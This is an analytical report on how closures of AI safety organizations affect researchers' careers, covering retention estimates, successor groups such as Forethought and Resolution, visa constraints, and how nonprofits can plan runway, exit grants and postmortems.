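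People may also become more likely to leave as the work wears them down. In a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety and other causes popular in effective altruism, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate these figures. Even so, some of those who leave the field after a closure will have been close to leaving already, and losing their job may only have prompted the final decision.

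### The case that the field takes people back

The field's growth is one reason to think that closures mostly move people within it. By 2025, employers were adding roughly 100 technical posts a year, several times as many as the recorded closures removed. New employers also had good reason to want displaced staff, who already thought the problem was serious and were known to people in the field.

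Recent interviews about hiring support this last point, although they are mainly about outsiders trying to get in. Experienced professionals from law, government and technology said they were screened for familiarity with the community's events, programmes and vocabulary, and people who did the hiring described the same practice. This screening favours someone who has just spent four years at the Future of Humanity Institute over a civil servant with fifteen years' experience.

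The Future of Humanity Institute's farewell statement, which is still on its website, predicted that alumni would continue working on the same questions at Oxford and elsewhere. It added that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now study topics that once depended on one philosophy department. The careers of the fourteen people traced support this, though the institute had every reason to sound hopeful.

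OpenAI has made similar assurances about its own staff. After it broke up the Mission Alignment team, a spokesperson said the remaining six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. If that is right, they all stayed in the field. But the spokesperson could not say which teams they had joined, so outsiders could not check the claim. When the Superalignment team ended, the company said the team's work would be more closely integrated with other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That promise concerned the work rather than the staff, and about half of the company's wider group of AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

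### The case that some people disappear

The opposing view is that closures push out people whose careers nobody has tracked. The field could reabsorb its well-known researchers while losing assistants, event organizers and first-time researchers, and the published record would look much as it does now. There is some reason to expect this, since late grants in American medical laboratories harmed trainees the most.

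Job growth also helps less if many more people want the jobs. One AI safety organization received 670 applications for one special-projects job. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, or about eighteen per place. An operations manager whose nonprofit has closed may run out of savings before a long hiring process ends, and can usually find work outside the field much sooner.

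*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified AI safety papers by subject and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of them in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. A theorist who loses a post therefore enters a large job market, but most of the jobs are in other areas of research.

The fall is probably exaggerated. According to the paper, shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and 2020 appears to be one of them, since six papers out of 34 would give 17.6%. If the total number of safety papers rose about 29-fold between 2020 and 2025, the share could also have fallen this far without any drop in the number of agent foundations papers. And many agent foundations researchers publish on forums instead of at conferences. But only a very large error would reverse the trend, which is consistent with the difficulty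 MIRI's former theorists had finding money.

In the combined table, only nine of the 39 people are known to have kept the same research agenda, so the share who did is between 23% and 67%, depending on the people whose outcomes are unknown. Someone who cares about the total number of people working on AI safety can be fairly relaxed about the closures, but someone who thinks a particular line of research is essential has more to worry about, even if all the people with unknown outcomes are still in the field.

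Closures probably move established researchers within the field rather than push them out, especially those who can run experiments on language models or work on AI policy. These researchers had several possible employers, and almost all who can be traced found one. The same conclusion is closer to a guess for operations staff, field-builders and junior theorists. There is no good evidence that they left in large numbers, but the evidence that they stayed is mostly general remarks by people who knew them.

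### Do safety jobs at AI companies count?

Four of the 21 people who stayed now work on safety or governance at companies that build advanced AI: Leike at Anthropic, Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind, Dylan Scandinaro at OpenAI, and Sutskever at his own company. Some people in AI safety would not count these four as having stayed.

One reason is that a company can reassign its safety researchers whenever its priorities change, as OpenAI has done repeatedly. Another is that it can restrict what they publish, so people outside it may never see their findings. The work may also help the company release more powerful models sooner, which critics of the companies regard as the danger itself.

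*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that safety-minded staff who leave OpenAI tend to go to Anthropic or to new ventures, which concentrates safety expertise outside the largest laboratory. Whatever they discover there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models, which is a real drawback if the least careful company matters most. But this objection concerns how researchers are distributed, and it would apply equally if they had all moved to a university. Companies can also adopt published methods without hiring the people who invented them.

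The argument for counting researchers who join AI companies as still in the field is that they do the same kind of research, often with better tools. A nonprofit can rarely train a large model or examine one before its release. Leike was already at an AI company before he changed employers, and he went on working on alignment, so it would be odd to say that he had left the field. Researchers inside a company may also be able to stop a bad decision that outsiders would learn about only afterwards.

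Jobs that mix safety and capabilities work are harder to classify. One MATS graduate who reported working on AI capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so this person was both making the company's models more capable and trying to make them safe. An outsider can't tell from a job title how much of each kind of work someone does.

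It makes sense to count members of safety teams as retained, since the categories are based only on the work. But anyone who publishes a retention figure should list the company jobs separately, so that readers who disagree can subtract them. Subtracting the four here lowers the range by ten points, from 54–97% to 44–87%. The seventeen missing people account for 44 points of uncertainty.

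## What is lost when the researchers stay, and what reduces the loss?

Research can suffer even when every researcher stays in the field, because people who move separately lose time and colleagues, and sometimes have to change subject. Parts of the Future of Humanity Institute's macrostrategy research continue in smaller organizations, but the closest successor concentrates on AI. MIRI's agent foundations researchers had no common employer for about two years before several of them regrouped. Nobody appears to have taken over Arkose's calls to experienced machine-learning researchers.

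### Macrostrategy after Oxford

*Macrostrategy Research Group*, a page on the Future of Humanity Institute's old website, lists a broad range of topics. They include superintelligence, the size of various existential risks, population ethics, game theory, the ethics of human enhancement, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien civilizations. The page also lists anthropics, the study of evidence that depends on someone being alive to observe it. For example, humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody would be around to notice if humanity had gone extinct.

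Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that started in mid-2024, is the closest thing to a successor. Its co-founders include the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team. Forethought cites that team and both closed Oxford institutes as its inspiration on its *Donate* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, calls Forethought "a spiritual successor" to the Future of Humanity Institute and the worldview team, though in a testimonial on the same fundraising page.

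Most of Forethought's people are new. Its *About us* page listed thirteen staff in October 2026, nine of them researchers, and none was among the eighteen people traced from the Future of Humanity Institute. The list includes a Mia Taylor, very probably the research director who left the Center on Long-Term Risk in August 2025. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) announced plans to work on space governance with Toby Ord, formerly of the institute.

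Forethought published more than twenty papers in its first year. The papers covered how a small group could use AI to seize power, how quickly AI might speed up its own development, and how to reach a very good future rather than just survive. Forethought also planned work on the character of AI systems and on deals people might make with them. Its plans did not include anthropics, the Fermi paradox or human enhancement.

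Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for about thirteen full-time posts in 2026, or $5.1 million for sixteen if it could raise the money. The Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff at its peak, but that number included its governance and biosecurity teams, so the difference doesn't show that macrostrategy itself has shrunk by two-thirds.

For a while, the Mimir Center in Stockholm covered some of the subjects that Forethought leaves out. The center, which Anders Sandberg joined, was a project of the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS). IFFS's *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* lists nine people and topics such as the management of space, social collapse and emulated minds (human minds copied into computers). The project had a fixed term of 2023 to 2025, with less than two years left when Sandberg joined from an institute that was closing. Its former leader, Karim Jebari,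 now describes it mostly in the past tense, although his staff profile, *Karim Jebari*, mentions an educational board game for policymakers that he is still developing within it.

Bostrom still directs research at his Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Its staff numbers and budget are not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the institute he lost.

### Agent foundations, apart and together again

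Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI's agent foundations team left, and he kept working largely on his own. MATS still listed him as independent in late 2025, well over a year later. According to his *Understanding Trust project update*, he supervised four newcomers in spring 2025, and two of them became co-authors of his paper on when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. That paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In a second paper, he assumed that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is closer to a real machine's situation.

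Conferences gave the scattered researchers somewhere to meet. Iliad, an umbrella organization for mathematical work on alignment, held its first large conference in summer 2024, around the time the team left MIRI. Iliad said it planned for 150 to 200 people at its third, in August 2026, covering agent foundations among other subjects. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a smaller meeting in March 2026 for about 35 people, the third in a series solely on agent foundations.

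Newcomers also entered the field. The *Contributors* page of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, lists a physicist who became interested in the subject at a training camp in January 2024 and a mathematics undergraduate in São Paulo. The published literature is still small. *Theory*, part of an online review of alignment research, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under "tiling agents", the research programme on self-trust that Demski pursues.

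The theorists then found a place at a much better-funded organization. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group working on the theory of how neural networks learn, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. They soon renamed it Resolution. That summer, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would work there with Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, continuing research "in the spirit of" MIRI's team.

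Garrabrant was one of the seventeen people with unknown destinations in the combined count. Moving him to "same agenda" raises the number known to have stayed from 21 to 22 of 39, and the minimum share who stayed from 54% to 56%.

The team's first projects are Demski's research on trust, better foundations for game theory, and a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's earlier work. The old questions have therefore survived, but Gillen agrees with much of the reasoning that led MIRI's leaders to stop funding work on them. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. He still concluded that someone should keep working on the theory in case there is time.

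Resolution also hopes to use AI to speed up theoretical research. Gillen joined partly to try this, but worried that it could help make AI more capable. He thinks Resolution will probably avoid that kind of work, and he does not want the team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

Junior theorists have gained less from the new host. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years but does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers. Gillen's team hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later. Iliad may help sooner, since it is adding three fellowship cohorts before the end of 2026, according to self embedded agent, a forum user who posts its announcements.

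### Who now calls the machine-learning experts?

Arkose looked for people who had not applied to anything. According to Arkose, 179 of its 311 calls began with an email to someone whose paper had been accepted at one of the three main machine-learning conferences. Its staff selected the people they thought would benefit most, then talked to them individually. When Arkose closed, a commenter knew of no other organization doing the same thing, and Arkose offered to advise anyone who wanted to try.

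No organization has announced that it will succeed Arkose. The largest alternative for established researchers is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with outside partners. UK AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The programme had £27 million available in total. Many of the applicants presumably work at universities with no AI safety group, so the programme reaches some of the people Arkose wanted to reach. But applicants had to know about the programme and have a research proposal, whereas Arkose's calls were meant for people at an earlier stage.

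Events can also introduce experienced researchers to the field. The nonprofit FAR.AI brought together more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts in March 2026, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A two-day workshop gives a curious professor contacts, but it doesn't give her an adviser who has read her papers and can suggest where to start.

The field may not have lost much when Arkose's calls ended. Arkose never showed that the calls changed people's careers, and AI safety is far better known among machine-learning researchers than when they began. But Arkose's staff had learned which researchers answer its emails and what they ask, and anyone restarting the calls would have to learn much of that from scratch.

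### Can anyone rebuild a closed institute?

In the Future of Humanity Institute's final report, Sandberg takes some comfort that the institute "did not live past its time". Organizations can lose sight of their mission and keep absorbing money that newer groups could use better. He adds that the institute seeded many organizations, fields and topics.

An unnamed member is less hopeful in the same report, and thinks the institute depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, not on a management method. An administrator who copied its short contracts and informal meetings without those people would be practising a "cargo cult", imitating the outward form without what made it work. The member accepts, though, that much of the culture has spread to other groups.

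The institute often passed subjects on to other groups, which supports Sandberg's view about research topics. While the institute was healthy, its research on systemic risk in insurance moved to another Oxford institute, and a project on which jobs machines might automate continued in a separate Oxford programme. The most successful example is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is now larger than its parent.

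But a successor that continues the institute's work on a subject may not have its ability to find new ones. Sandberg concedes that many of the offshoots are unlike the institute or have different goals. Most specialize in a subject that the institute helped to establish, and their funders expect them to keep working on it. Forethought comes closest to the institute's approach because it aims to support excellent people working on poorly defined problems, though nearly always ones related to AI.

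Sandberg also writes that the institute could have achieved far more than it did, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it ended at the right time. Its staff were still starting research on new subjects near the end, including digital minds and the physical limits of future civilizations. A better case for his view is that most of the people who made the institute valuable had already left by 2023 because of the freeze, so keeping it open would have preserved little.

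Several former colleagues in agent foundations came back together, but only because they had kept working on the subject and a new organization had money for them. They also lost two years of close contact. Resolution's founders argue that separate organizations might exchange ideas only every six months. At that rate, the colleagues would have exchanged ideas four times in two years, compared with about a hundred times if they had met weekly in one office. Their actual loss was probably smaller, since Demski wrote a detailed review of Eisenstat's theory while they worked apart.

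The member therefore seems right about teams, and Sandberg about topics. Anyone planning a closure would do better to keep a few close collaborators together than to save the institution's name. In the study of bankrupt American companies, inventors likewise lost less when they moved with people they had worked with before.

### The cost of waiting

A researcher who eventually finds a good post can still lose months to applications and uncertainty, as Demski did. He later secured funding for 2025 and 2026, but by January 2026 he was already asking donors about support for 2027.

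Foreign staff may not be able to wait. In the United States, workers on several common employment visas, including the H-1B for skilled workers and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, can usually stay for up to 60 days after a job ends, or until their authorized stay expires if that comes first. This grace period is discretionary, according to guidance from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) that Temple University reproduces. Workers can use it to find a new sponsor, apply for another status or prepare to leave. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, which the agency has since archived as out of date, warned that some people wrongly assume they must leave within 60 days, when an application could let them stay longer.

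The Department of Homeland Security wants to abolish the American 60-day grace period, which has existed since 2017 according to Drexel University's *Potential Elimination of the 60-Day Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DHS Moves Closer to Eliminating the 60-Day Grace Period for H-1B Workers* reports that the White House finished reviewing the proposal on 27 August 2026, allowing the department to publish it for public comment. The grace period still applied that month.

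Britain also typically allows 60 days, or less if the visa expires sooner, but they run from the date of a Home Office letter shortening the visa. The Home Office sends that letter after the employer reports the end of the sponsored job, which the employer must do within ten working days, according to the law firm Richmond Chambers. Chambers and Partners' *What Happens If You Lose Your Skilled Worker Job in the UK* adds that the right to work ends as soon as the sponsorship does, and that family members' visas end on the same day as the worker's. A new sponsor must pay at least £41,700 a year or the going rate for the job, whichever is higher.

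Suppose Ana, the invented agent foundations researcher, holds an H-1B visa and her job ends on 30 June. Her 60-day grace period ends on 29 August. If she applies for a grant the day her job ends and the funder takes four months to decide, she will get an answer at the end of October. Even a grant might not help, because a grant to an individual doesn't provide an employer to sponsor her. Demski could open a Patreon account and return to his research, but a colleague on a sponsored visa might have had to take the first available job at a technology company or leave the country.

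Nobody has counted how many AI safety researchers have had to move abroad or change subject for visa reasons after a closure. They would be easy to miss, since a theorist who takes an ordinary engineering job to keep a visa looks much like one who wanted the higher salary.

### Deciding while there is still money

An organization can protect its staff from some of this by deciding early whether to close. The first step is to calculate its runway, the number of months its money will last at its present rate of spending. A nonprofit with $600,000 in reserve that spends $75,000 a month has a runway of eight months.

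It can't safely wait eight months, however, because closing costs money too. Staff need notice and perhaps severance, and someone has to finish the accounts, end the lease and transfer unfinished projects. If an orderly wind-down costs $225,000, the nonprofit must decide while it still has that amount:

($600,000 − $225,000) ÷ $75,000 = 5 months

If a funder needs four months to answer, the nonprofit has to apply by the end of the first month.

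| End of month | Money left | What the director must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $525,000 | Submit the grant application |
| 5 | $225,000 | Begin closing if the funder has refused or not replied |
| 7 | $75,000 | Too late: only a third of the wind-down cost remains |
| 8 | $0 | Normal spending has used up the reserve |

How early a nonprofit must apply depends heavily on how fast the funder decides. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. The nonprofit in the example could apply to a funder that fast halfway through its fourth month, but if the funder took six months, it should have applied a month before the calculation began. Most applicants cannot expect a grant as quickly as Resolution got one, since its founders were well known and the funder wanted to support work on that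 scale.

Forethought left itself more time to raise money. It says it launched with enough money to last until about March 2026 and wanted to extend its runway to two years. In late 2025 it began another appeal with about a year's funding left. Few small nonprofits have donors who make that possible, but any director can work out the latest date they can safely apply for funding and tell the board when it is approaching.

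### Notice, severance and exit grants

Early notice, which Lewis Hammond did not get at the Future of Humanity Institute, helps most when staff depend on their employer for a visa. An extra month of notice keeps them employed and delays the start of their visa grace period, whereas a month's severance paid after the job ends gives them no extra time in the country. But early notice may also lead staff with good prospects to leave at once, which can force an organization to close when it might have been saved.

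The severance terms in these closures are not public, so the best evidence for paying people to stay comes from elsewhere. George Soros's emergency grants to Soviet scientists suggest that such payments would help a theorist with few possible employers more than an engineer whom any AI company would hire.

A funder can provide the money through an exit grant, a last grant that lets an organization wind down or look for other support. If a funder refused to renew the example nonprofit's grant but promised $225,000 for closing, the director could spend the whole reserve on normal work and decide at the end of month eight instead of month five, leaving three more months to apply to other funders.

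Funders could object to exit grants because they would be paying an organization they no longer think worth supporting, and the money might save more research at another group. This objection is weaker if the grant goes to the staff instead of the organization. Open Philanthropy gave career-transition money this way after FTX's collapse but published no results. Arkose, AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy have not reported receiving exit grants, so closures with and without them cannot be usefully compared.

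### Changing hosts

Fiscal sponsorship can save a team when its host no longer wants it but donors still want to fund it. MIRI had already sponsored AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, in this way, so legal obstacles alone probably don't explain why it refused to do the same for its agent foundations team.

Sponsorship saves a small group legal and accounting work, but it doesn't supply donations. Apart Research nearly ran out of money even though it had a sponsor. The sponsor also remains legally responsible, so it may refuse work it considers risky, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers found with their parent charity.

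Forethought avoided some of the setup work by taking over the legal structure of the Forethought Foundation, an older body that had wound down its fellowships and other activities. Its founders describe the new group as a separate project and the continuity as "mainly legal/administrative". An organization that has ended its activities can therefore still help a new one if its trustees keep it in good order.

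Spinning out early, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did, keeps more of a team's research intact than any of these measures. But that team was already well established, so its success doesn't show that a weaker one would have survived on its own. A spin-out also needs to begin before the crisis is obvious, when staff have the least reason to give up a famous university's name.

### Leaving a record

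A closing organization can help people outside it by publishing a postmortem, an account of what it tried and why it ended. Sandberg's report is the most detailed one in this field. He advises future institutes to find friendly people who can explain the institute to its host institution. He also argues that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

There is little evidence that anyone has acted on this advice. Forethought's founders chose to set it up as an independent company in Oxford rather than a university institute. That is consistent with Sandberg's warnings, but by then they had many other reasons to avoid the university.

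A postmortem is most clearly useful when an organization leaves research unpublished, as MIRI did with the programme it gave up on in 2020. A researcher who now has a similar idea cannot find out whether MIRI's engineers tried it or, if they did, what went wrong.
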